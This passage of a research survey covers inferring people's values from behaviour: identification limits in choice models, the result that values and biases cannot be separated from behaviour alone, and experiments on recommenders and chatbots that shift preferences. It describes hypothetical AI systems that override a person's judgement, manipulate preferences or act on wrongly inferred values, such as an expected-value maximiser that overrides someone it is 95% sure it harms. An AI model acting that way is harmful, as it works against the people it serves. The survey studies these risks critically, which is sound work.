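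All these results assume that the distribution of the random shocks is known, and they usually assume the logit form. Norets and Shimizu (2023), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, instead let the data inform the distribution's shape. In a model of medical care and absence from work, this made the estimated utilities and counterfactual predictions more uncertain. In simulations where the shocks did not have the standard form, the usual logit model gave misleading results, especially for counterfactuals.

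Unmeasured differences between people make it even harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Magnac and Thesmar consider a population with two hidden types and find that, within certain limits, almost any behaviour by one type would fit the data. They can recover the utilities if they assume, among other conditions, that a person's type adds a constant to utility and stops having an effect after a certain date. Differences in taste between a platform's users seem unlikely to stop having an effect.

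If no believable assumption gives a single answer, an analyst can report the range of answers consistent with the data. In the click example, suppose some users have fixed tastes and the rest form habits. The logs look the same whatever the mixture, so the click rate after three forced plays could be anything from 50% to 80%. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) provides methods for calculating such ranges in dynamic models. It reconsiders an earlier study, which found that, of three kinds of export subsidy, subsidising the cost of entering the export market gave the lowest return. This result held under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if what a firm recovers when it stops exporting doesn't vary with its circumstances. Without this assumption, the entry subsidy might do better than the others.

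Platforms could also ask people how likely they would be to choose each option in various situations, which *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* suggests as a complement to records of choices. For instance, a platform could ask the drama's viewers whether they would still watch the first episode if there were a recap. Their answers would help to distinguish those who plan ahead from those who hate cliffhangers, if people can predict their own behaviour. Magnac and Thesmar's model already assumes that people correctly anticipate the consequences of their choices. If biased or irrational people don't, even more combinations of utilities and expectations will fit the same behaviour.

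## Separating what people value from how they reason

People make systematic mistakes, but economists' models of choice usually assume that they choose well according to their own preferences, apart from some random noise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But an observer who assumed a different bias, a weakness for immediate pleasure, might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An AI system that relied on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

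To infer what people value, a system needs a model of their planner, the process (including its biases) that turns values into behaviour.

### Any values fit any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what a person values and how she reasons. A person's policy, π, gives what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, gives how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

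The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so no further observation could help. The theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Everything Bob does is therefore compatible with his caring only about gardening, as long as he pursues it badly in a particular way. Behaviour leaves some ambiguity about the values of perfectly rational people too, but when the planner is unknown, behaviour rules out no reward function.

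A system that acts on the wrong values can do a lot of damage. The regret of a policy is the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total that the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt and others had proved for a similar problem. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R).

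Suppose that, under one reward function, the best policy scores 100 and the worst scores 0. A policy that scores 70 has a regret of 30. If the person's values are the exact opposite, the worst policy becomes the best, and the same policy has a regret of 70. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. Without some assumption about the planner, the system cannot rule out either set of values.

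### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores its input looks contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They construct three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Suppose Alice wants to eat healthily and has salad for lunch, but orders fast food late at night.

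| Pair | Planner | Values | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns the observed behaviour, whatever the values | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| (p_g, R_π) | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always wants exactly what she is doing |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |

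The proof that these pairs are simple starts from the fact that applying the planner to the reward function produces π. A program for any compatible pair is therefore nearly a program for π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each of the three pairs needs only a few lines of code beyond that. The proof assumes a programming language that can express operations such as "pick the highest-scoring action" briefly. This is hard to dispute for ordinary languages, but there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account of Alice takes a single character and everything else is very long.

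Under the same assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every pair has a reversed twin of similar complexity. If (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that acts on the opposite of whatever values it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Suppose the sensible account is that Alice values her health but gives in when she is tired. In the twin account, she wants to ruin her health but pursues the opposite of what she wants, with the same lapses when she is tired. A system that adopted the twin account would predict her behaviour perfectly while working against her.

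Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this only informally. A full account would have to quantify every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and the account would have to explain that difference. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and a person's own judgement can change after hearing an argument. The sensible account therefore includes information about whoever is judging, which the behaviour does not contain. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for deriving values from behaviour.

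These arguments are plausible, but much of the problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Even if the sensible account were the simplest of all, an account that reversed both the person's values and their reasoning would be about as simple.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the absurd pairs remain simple when one also counts running time. Limiting the complexity of the values or of the planner separately fails because one of the two is trivial in each absurd pair.

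### Changed values or overridden judgement

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply this framework to manipulation. They add a switch to the person's situation. When the switch is off, the system leaves her alone and she rationally pursues her true values. When it is on, the system has intervened, for instance with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, and she behaves exactly like someone with different values chosen by the system. Her policy covers both positions of the switch, so the observer knows how the intervention changes her behaviour.

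Three accounts fit this behaviour:

- she now wants something else and pursues it rationally;
- she wants what she always wanted, but the system has overridden her judgement;
- the system has overridden her judgement, but by coincidence it makes her do exactly what she now wants.

If a person's behaviour changes after an intervention, that rules out only the possibility that she kept both her old values and her full rationality, because then she would have behaved as before. After a month of conspiracy videos, Bob may have new values or he may have lost control of his judgement, and his viewing history fits both explanations.

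The difference affects how a system that scores outcomes by Bob's values will score further videos. If the videos have changed his values, each further video scores +100, and a shift penalty has to offset that gain. If they have overridden his judgement, each video still scores −100, however eagerly he clicks, and the shift penalty doesn't apply because his preferences haven't changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann define a system as overriding a person's values when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by those values. Unlike the definition of an influence incentive, this one has no baseline policy. It therefore has the strange result that a system overrides an irrational person's values if it fails to make her perfectly rational. They concede that their framework doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

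### Why an uncertain system may still override people

One might hope that a system unsure of a person's values would be cautious about interfering with her. Suppose the system is 95% confident in her true values, which yield 20 if it leaves her alone and 18 if it overrides her. It gives 5% credence to an alternative, on which the intervention would give her new values that are very easy to satisfy. If the system leaves her alone, the alternative also yields 20, because the two accounts agree about that case. If it overrides her, the alternative yields 100. Overriding her then has an expected value of

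0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 18 = 22.1,

compared with 20 for leaving her alone. A system that maximises expected value overrides her, even though it is 95% confident that this makes her worse off.

Any credence above 2.4% produces this result. The system also chooses what the person will pursue after the intervention, so it can search for whatever is easiest to satisfy. If it found something that yielded 1,000, a credence of 0.2% would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward makes up for a small probability.

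Both accounts predict the same behaviour from her, so observing more of it would not change their relative probability. The 5% is what the designer assumed at the start.

The calculation also adds scores from two rival accounts of what she values, which raises the same problem of finding a common scale as adding the two Bobs' scores. A designer could rescale the accounts so that the best achievable outcome is worth 20 on each. The alternative account would then give 20 if the system overrides her and 4 if it leaves her alone. At 5% credence in that account, leaving her alone scores 19.2 and overriding her scores 18.1, so the system leaves her alone. Above about 11% credence, the system again has an incentive to override her.

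If the person is less than fully rational, the system can have a reason to override her even when it is certain of her values. Suppose her own choices would produce a reward of 15 and perfect choices would produce 20. The system gains 5 by changing her so that she pursues her own values perfectly. She may object because she wants to run her own life, but the calculation counts her objection only if the reward function includes it.

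### Assumptions that people share

People judge one another's values every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and nobody can learn them from observation alone. If researchers could identify a small set of these assumptions, they could build them into AI systems and learn the rest from data.

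*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines one such assumption, that people choose rationally. It uses an earlier experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes rational choosers. When the language model GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated at 0.97 with people's.

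The assumption is much less accurate as a description of what people do. In a large set of choices between gambles, people's choices correlated at only 0.48 with picking the higher average payoff, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated with it at 0.94. Turning down a risky gamble can be rational, so these figures probably exaggerate how irrational people are. Even so, people and the language model agree partly because they make the same mistake.

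This assumption is particularly unhelpful for detecting manipulation. If Bob is rational both before and after the videos, his new viewing habits can only mean that he has new values.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that one can recover the values behind a choice "from the choice itself", with a calibrated degree of uncertainty. This is consistent with the theorem because the method assumes a model of how people choose, and the theorem implies only that this model could not have come from their choices.

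*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) instead assumes that a recommender's users have a rational "system 2", which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1", which decides for how long. In this model, only system 2 reflects what the user really wants. Someone who puts on music while working may want something calm but listen for longer to a favourite singer who distracts her. Starting a song then counts as evidence of her true interests, but how long she listens does not.

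Shirali's assumption is reasonable for someone with stable interests and poor self-control. But the model holds a user's interests fixed throughout a session, and a user whose interests change between sessions counts as a different type of user. If the recommender gradually changed what her rational side wanted, the new wants would count as her true interests in the model.

### Learning the biases

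Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could learn people's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of them also made their choices with some randomness. A neural network learned a planner from 8,000 demonstrations and used it to infer what each person valued. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum reward a system would earn by acting on the inferred values.

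To get around the theorem, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also needed one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the algorithm the person's goals in 7,000 of the tasks. In the other, they gave it no goals but started it from a planner that imitated a perfectly rational person.

Across all the simulated people, the version with known goals earned an average of 89.5% of the maximum reward, and the version without them earned slightly less. A network that assumed perfect rationality earned 67%, and one that assumed rationality plus noise earned 80%. When the algorithm had neither known goals nor a rational starting point, it earned roughly nothing, which is consistent with the theorem that data alone are not enough.

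Learning the planner also made the inferences less precise. For a perfectly rational person, an exact model of rationality earned 98%, while the learned planners earned about 87%. But the exact model earned only 9% for an otherwise rational person whose choices were noisy. The better approach therefore depends on how confident the designer is about the bias.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to driving. They simulated drivers who tended to notice some things and overlook others. In scenes from real traffic, their method could recover a driver's biases from about 12 minutes of simulated driving. In a simpler driving world, some of the more dangerous biases were harder to recover. A driver inclined to overlook parked cars, for example, still usually noticed them because the consequences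 of hitting one would be so severe. The method was given the drivers' goals and a list of possible biases from the start, and Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tested it on human drivers.

A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie beyond a dangerous hole. A rational person always walks away from the hole, whichever reward is larger, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which reveals what she prefers.

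Other researchers adjust how much a system relies on each piece of human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises earlier methods for discounting every answer to a question that tends to trigger a bias, including answers from people who avoided the bias. It instead adjusts the assumed rationality of each response. But this still requires a standard for judging which responses are biased, and that standard is another normative assumption.

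Methods that learn biases also need to hold something fixed, which is a problem when people change. Suppose a designer learns Bob's planner from his first month on a platform and uses it to interpret his behaviour in the sixth. Any change in his behaviour will then look like a change in his values. If the designer instead holds his values fixed and relearns the planner, the same change will look like a new bias. The designer has to decide whether Bob's values or his planner changed before the algorithm can interpret his behaviour.

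### Asking people

A person's policy covers everything she does, including how she answers questions about what she values. Her answers therefore narrow down her values only if the designer also assumes something about how she produces them, for instance that she knows what she wants and reports it honestly. This assumption is often sensible, and it rules out most of the absurd pairs of values and reasoning.

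The way a question is asked can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate but not when they read the equivalent death rate. People's stated preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studies how well repeated questions reveal changes in moral views. More than 400 people each took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, deciding which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair of patients came up again, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the decision was difficult.

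Some participants came to base their decisions on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. An AI system should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that reflects what a person values, but the choices did not show which had occurred in any individual. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

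Reasons would help distinguish tiredness from reflection, but would be less useful with Bob, who can probably give plenty of reasons for his new beliefs, many of them from the videos.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, protects the values that users state. An assistant loses five points for directly pressuring a user to abandon a stated value, and three for subtler steering, such as raising counterarguments the user didn't ask for. This rule is clear and easy to apply, but it has the same weaknesses as other objectives that protect present preferences. For example, a therapy chatbot could lose points for questioning a harmful value that Charlie had stated.

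The speed of a change might also be informative. Rahman and colleagues note that a person's overall ranking of values generally changes slowly, over years, while a short conversation may only alter which values are active. A designer could therefore treat sudden changes as suspect and slow ones as genuine. This would catch a shift that fades within an hour, but it would miss a recommender that gradually manipulated someone over several years. It would also wrongly flag someone who changed her mind overnight for good reasons.

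### Looking inside the brain

Different values can produce the same behaviour, though the reasoning behind it may differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. In this hand, two opposite motives could lead her to call. She may want his money and expect to win, having estimated her chances from the cards. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident.

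If a poker player were a computer program, researchers could read her code to see whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. This works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability. A brain has no labels, so researchers would need to make assumptions to work out what its signals mean.

Brain data may also fail to distinguish genuine changes of mind from manipulation. Kanwal and Tran cite brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represents value. If a recommender pushed Bob into a choice and his brain then adjusted to it, a scan might show that his values had changed, but not whether the designer should respect the change.

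### Language models as judges

Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about what people want and why they fail to get it, so they may contain many of the normative assumptions that people share, without anyone having to write them down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) sketches how such models could represent what a person believes when she gives feedback, so that a system can separate her values from her mistakes. The paper proves that a more general model works just as well as the true model of her beliefs, provided that it can represent everything in the true one.

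Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, have already used a language model to judge influence on a large scale. Claude Opus 4.5 rated conversations from a sample of 1.5 million between users and the chatbot Claude. Among other things, it looked for users who handed their moral judgements over to the chatbot, and severe cases of this occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, although the scale had only four levels.

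These ratings measure the potential for distorted values, because a user's authentic values rarely appear in a transcript. To find actual distortion, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as regret. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found evidence in 0.018% of conversations that users had acted against their own values, but detected no cases of distorted value judgements. They stress that such cases may still have occurred, since people may never return to the chatbot to express regret.

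Regret is also a poor test for lasting changes in values, because people usually judge a past action by the values they hold afterwards. Derek hates his life as a poet, so he would regret the push that led him into it. Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad he saw the videos, so a test for regret would miss him.

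## Testing predictions about preferences that nobody came to hold

Each person lives through only one history, so nobody can ask the Bob who never saw the conspiracy videos what he wants. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, illustrate it with a doctor who would like to give an experimental drug only to patients who would survive with it and die without it. The doctor sees only what happens to each patient under the treatment they received, so nobody can check afterwards which patients belonged to that group.

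Predictions of counterfactual preferences have the same problem. But the model behind such a prediction also makes other predictions, which researchers can check against what happened.

### Choices hidden from the model

The easiest test is to hide some of the users' choices while training the model and then see how well it predicts them. A platform can do this with its existing logs. Hiding everyone's last few months of choices is a better test of forecasting than hiding choices from the middle of their histories, because a model can often predict a click in the middle from the clicks on either side.

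If a model fails this test, it is wrong about how preferences change, how people choose, or both. In the 2022 study of the shift penalty, larger errors in the choice model worsened predictions of choices. A model that passes may still be wrong about whether anyone's preferences changed, since the fixed-taste and habit models of political videos predict the logged clicks equally well. The test also covers only recommenders that the platform has already used, and the baseline is often a recommender that it hasn't used.

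### Behaviour under a new recommender

A harder test is to predict what users will do under an unfamiliar recommender, then introduce it and compare their behavior with the prediction. For instance, turning on autoplay would distinguish the fixed-taste model from the habit model.

If the platform introduces the new recommender for everyone at once, other events can distort the comparison. For example, if it launches in October of an election year and users click on more politics in November, the election may have caused the rise, and a model that predicted it may have been right by luck. Even without an election, a model can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about preferences, since people who plan ahead may change what they watch while their tastes stay the same. A model that is right about autoplay could also be wrong about random recommendations.

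### Comparing randomised groups

Randomisation controls for the election, because both groups live through it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this type, run on the social media platform X in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a feed selected and ranked by an algorithm and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The independent researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About a fifth of participants dropped out, slightly more often if they had to switch feeds (22.7% compared with 20.9%), and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85% of those who finished said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

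Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Among the 3,759 people who had previously used the algorithm, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

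Gauthier and colleagues think this happened partly because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users who switched to it began following such accounts, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher among those assigned to switch to the algorithm than among those assigned not to switch.

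Switching off a platform's algorithm for a random half of its present users may not reveal the baseline, because the effect of switching it off can differ greatly from the effect of never having had it. If the experiment found no effect on users' attitudes, the algorithm might still have influenced them. The results count against any preference-dynamics model in which attitudes depend only on the current feed, since such a model would predict that switching the algorithm on and off has equal and opposite effects.

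That argument isn't conclusive, because people had chosen their original feeds. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to have similar demographics, but people who pick a chronological feed may also differ from others in personality.

People who can go without a chatbot for a few weeks are easier to find than people who have never used a social media feed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks, while the control group only filled in the first and last surveys. About 16% of the chatbot users dropped out or missed sessions, compared with 10% of the control group. Any difference between a chatbot group and the control group includes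 the effect of sitting down 12 times to think about one's problems. Comparing the flattering chatbot with the neutral one removes that effect, but it also removes any other effect the two chatbots share.

The control group in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) kept using AI as usual for five weeks, while the other group used it every day for social and emotional purposes. Usual use is probably a more realistic baseline for many people than no use, but comparing the two groups measures only the effect of additional use. A designer who wants to know the effect of having a chatbot at all would need a different study.

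A randomised comparison can refute a model's prediction about the average preference in a group, or about how preferences are distributed within the group. As with the conspiracy videos, it can't show which individuals changed, or even how many.

### Asking again over several weeks

A single survey at the end can't distinguish a preference change that is still growing from one that appeared on the first day and has begun to fade. A preference-dynamics model needs to distinguish them because they imply different preferences next month.

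Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of five versions of an open AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They created the versions by adjusting the model's internal signals, making it range from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 90% of participants completed the study, and completion rates did not differ significantly between versions.

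In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew sadder over the month about finishing each week's conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. At the end, those who had talked to a warm version were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI company in future.

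Whether people came to prefer the warm chatbots more or less therefore depends on which question measures preference. A model trained on the daily ratings would correctly predict that a warm chatbot's appeal fades. It could predict ratings withheld from training very well and still fail to predict that people would want more of the chatbot. The effects also peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so a model in which attachment always increases with warmth would be wrong.

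In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked about preferences more directly, in a 28-day trial with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, they said whom they would talk to about personal problems, and they could choose both AI and a human.

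| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Confiding in a chatbot seems to make people more willing to do it again, but the personal and impersonal groups already differed by 11 points at the start, more than chance would usually produce with about 330 people in each. This may be because the analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, as the others left, missed sessions or didn't complete surveys. If people who disliked the idea of confiding in a chatbot tended to quit when told to do it, those who remained in the personal group would have been keener from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and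 still found an effect, but that adjustment can't correct for people leaving because their preferences were changing.

Their shorter experiments are less exposed to this problem. The researchers asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random. After a five-minute conversation, 70% of those who got a chatbot said they would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 46% of those who got a stranger. This is true state dependence, because partners were assigned at random rather than according to participants' existing tastes. But what people ultimately want may not have changed. Participants also found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected, by about one point on a seven-point scale, so they may have wanted support all along and learned that a chatbot could provide it.

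### People who disappear

Longer studies tend to lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the AI companion service Character.AI and got answers from only 439 of them (37%) about a year later. If 40% of those 439 had come to prefer AI company to human company, the share among all the original users would be between 15% (if none of the missing users had) and 78% (if all of them had). With the 90% retention that Kirk and colleagues achieved, the range would be 36% to 46%.

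The Character.AI study used a statistical correction for selective dropout, which produces a single estimate by making assumptions about how dropping out relates to the answers people would have given. Gauthier and colleagues instead calculated Lee bounds. They removed the highest answers from the group with less dropout until both groups had lost the same share of people, then started again and removed the lowest answers. The two results give a range for the effect on people who would have stayed in the study whichever group they were in. The ranges supported their conclusion that selective dropout did not explain the political effects.

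### After the experiment ends

The X experiment and the month-long ChatGPT trial both measured attitudes at the end of the treatment, so neither can show how long the changes lasted. Kirk and colleagues followed up with 1,506 other people a month after a single session with one of their chatbots, and found that the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how much these people wanted AI company. This suggests that the effect of one conversation fades, but it doesn't show what effect remains a month after twenty conversations.

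*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found a lasting effect. Participants discussed immoral acts with a chatbot in a session of less than an hour, and rated the same eight acts again two weeks later. By contrast, Rahman and colleagues found a shift in values that had nearly disappeared by the next task. The difference is hard to explain because one study asked about particular acts and the other about general values. A model that assumes every preference change fades at the same rate would probably get at least one of these results wrong.

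The chatbots in both month-long trials were also much weaker than today's, so the sizes of these effects may already be out of date.

### Asking people whether they endorse the change

If surveys show that a system has changed what people want, designers can ask those people whether they are glad it did. Widespread regret would be good evidence against a designer's assumption that the change was an improvement. Approval would be weaker evidence for that assumption, since Bob also approves of his change.

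General satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, but they could have enjoyed it without approving of becoming keener on AI company. They may not even have noticed that change, and people can't meaningfully endorse a change they are unaware of. The researchers asked participants to rate their intentions before and after the study, and to say whether they thought those intentions had changed. Comparing the change in ratings with these answers would show how aware people are of being influenced.

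Designers could also describe the change to the control group and ask whether they would want it, since that group is the best available substitute for the treated group as it would have been without the treatment. If the control group objects to a change that the treated group welcomes, designers know they have a case like Bob's or Diana's, but they still have to decide which group to listen to.

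### Why perfect experiments would not be enough

Researchers could not, in general, calculate the score that a path-specific objective gives to an action, even if they could run every possible experiment on an unlimited number of people who never dropped out and whose preferences were directly measurable.

Suppose a platform can notify a user about the first part of a political documentary. The default action is to send nothing. The three variables are whether the platform sends the notification, whether she watches part one tonight, and whether she clicks on part two tomorrow. Watching part one gives her the background to follow part two, which the designer treats as ordinary state, and a taste for politics, which the designer treats as delicate. She clicks on part two only if she has both.

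To score the notification, the objective combines the background she would have *with* the notification and the taste she would have *without* it. It therefore credits the notification with a click from her only if she would watch part one in both cases. In a randomised experiment, two thirds of users watch part one if notified and one third if not. These results are consistent with two very different populations.

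| Share of users | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| One third | Watch either way | Watch only if not notified |
| One third | Watch only if notified | Watch only if notified |
| One third | Never watch | Watch only if notified |

In population A, a third of users would watch in both cases, so sending the notification scores 1/3. In population B, nobody would watch in both cases, so sending it scores 0. Sending nothing scores 1/3 in either population. If the notification also carries an advert worth 0.1, sending it scores higher than sending nothing in population A (0.43 against 0.33) but lower in population B (0.10 against 0.33).

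To find out which population it has, the platform would need to observe the same person on the same evening both with and without the notification. Sending the notification on Monday and withholding it on Tuesday helps only if nothing relevant about her changes between the two days. That assumption is hard to justify in a study of how people change.

This example follows a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Their theorem concerns causal graphs in which an analyst keeps some paths from the action to the outcome and cuts others. Experiments cannot identify the effect along the remaining paths if the graph contains a variable W for which all of the following hold:

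- a path that the analyst keeps leads from the action to W;
- a path that the analyst keeps leads from W to the outcome;
- a path that the analyst cuts also leads from W to the outcome.

If there is no such variable, and no unmeasured factor affects more than one variable in the graph, experiments do identify the effect. Avin and colleagues call W a "recanting witness" because the calculation gives it a different value along each path, like a witness who changes her story. In the documentary example, W is whether the user watches part one.

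Their medical example shows that whether trials can answer a question depends on the details of the graph. AZT, a drug for AIDS patients, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the use of antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness, and no set of trials can give the answer. Trials can answer the same question about painkillers, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

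Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a path-specific objective covers more than one step, the ordinary state after the first action is a recanting witness. That state affects later rewards both directly and through later preferences. The problem does not arise over a single step, because the arrow that the objective cuts starts at the action itself.

The theorem implies that no experiment can confirm that the system is choosing the actions that the objective would favour if it were calculated correctly, but the theorem doesn't restore the system's incentive to manipulate people.

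### Assumptions that would settle the score

One option is to assume that everyone who would watch without the notification would also watch with it. Under that assumption, the notification scores 0.43 with the advert, and the platform should send it.

Farquhar and colleagues mention assuming some form of independence between counterfactuals, which designers can do in a simulation because they write its rules. Here it could mean that knowing whether a user would watch without the notification doesn't help predict whether she would watch with it. The share who would do both is then 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The notification scores 0.32 with the advert, just below the 0.33 for sending nothing, so the platform should not send it. Both assumptions are consistent with every experiment the platform could run, but they lead to different decisions. Independence seems the less plausible assumption for real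 people, since someone who likes politics is more likely to watch in both cases.

The difficulty also disappears if the two effects of watching add up. Suppose background and taste each add ½ to the chance of a click, regardless of the other. In both populations, the notification's score before the advert is then ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/3 = ½. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception for this reason. Koch and colleagues describe a similar result for decisions that take into account what would have happened otherwise. Experiments can identify the expected score if it is a sum of terms that each involve only one of the possible outcomes, and in general only then.

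The shift penalty is not such a sum, because it multiplies the features of the items a user chose under the system by the preferences the same user would have had under the baseline. Half of users might choose jazz under the system and half cookery, with preferences split equally under the baseline too. Nobody has shifted if the same people would like jazz in both cases, and everybody has if the two sets of jazz fans would not overlap at all. Two randomised groups would look the same either way. The natural-shifts objective avoids this problem because it does not need to match baseline preferences to individuals.

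*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about causal paths so that future randomised trials can answer them. For example, the platform could give some users a written summary of part one, which would supply the background but presumably not the taste. It would then learn how background alone affects clicks, which would be useful to know but is not the path-specific score. The paper proves that its approach and the older one remain closely linked except where there is a recanting witness.

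### Reporting a range

A designer who doesn't want to make any of these assumptions can calculate the limits of what is possible. If a share p of users watches with the notification and a share q watches without it, the share who would watch in both cases lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

When p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, the range is 0 to 1/3. With the advert included, the notification's score is between 0.10 and 0.43, which isn't enough to decide whether to send it.

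Knowing more about the users can narrow the range. Suppose a third of them regularly watch politics, and 90% of this group watch part one with the notification and 80% without it. Among the rest, the figures are 55% and 10%. The overall shares are still 2/3 and 1/3, but now between 70% and 80% of the regular viewers would watch in both cases, as would between 0% and 10% of the rest. The notification now scores between 0.33 and 0.43 with the advert, so sending it is at least as good as sending nothing, whichever population the platform has.

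These figures treat the shares as known exactly, whereas a real experiment would only estimate them. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, provide a method for reporting a set of counterfactual predictions together with the statistical uncertainty about that set. They applied it to airlines' decisions about which markets to serve, and the calculations took less than an hour on an ordinary computer. More data would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but the range from 0.33 to 0.43 would remain however many people the platform included in its experiment.

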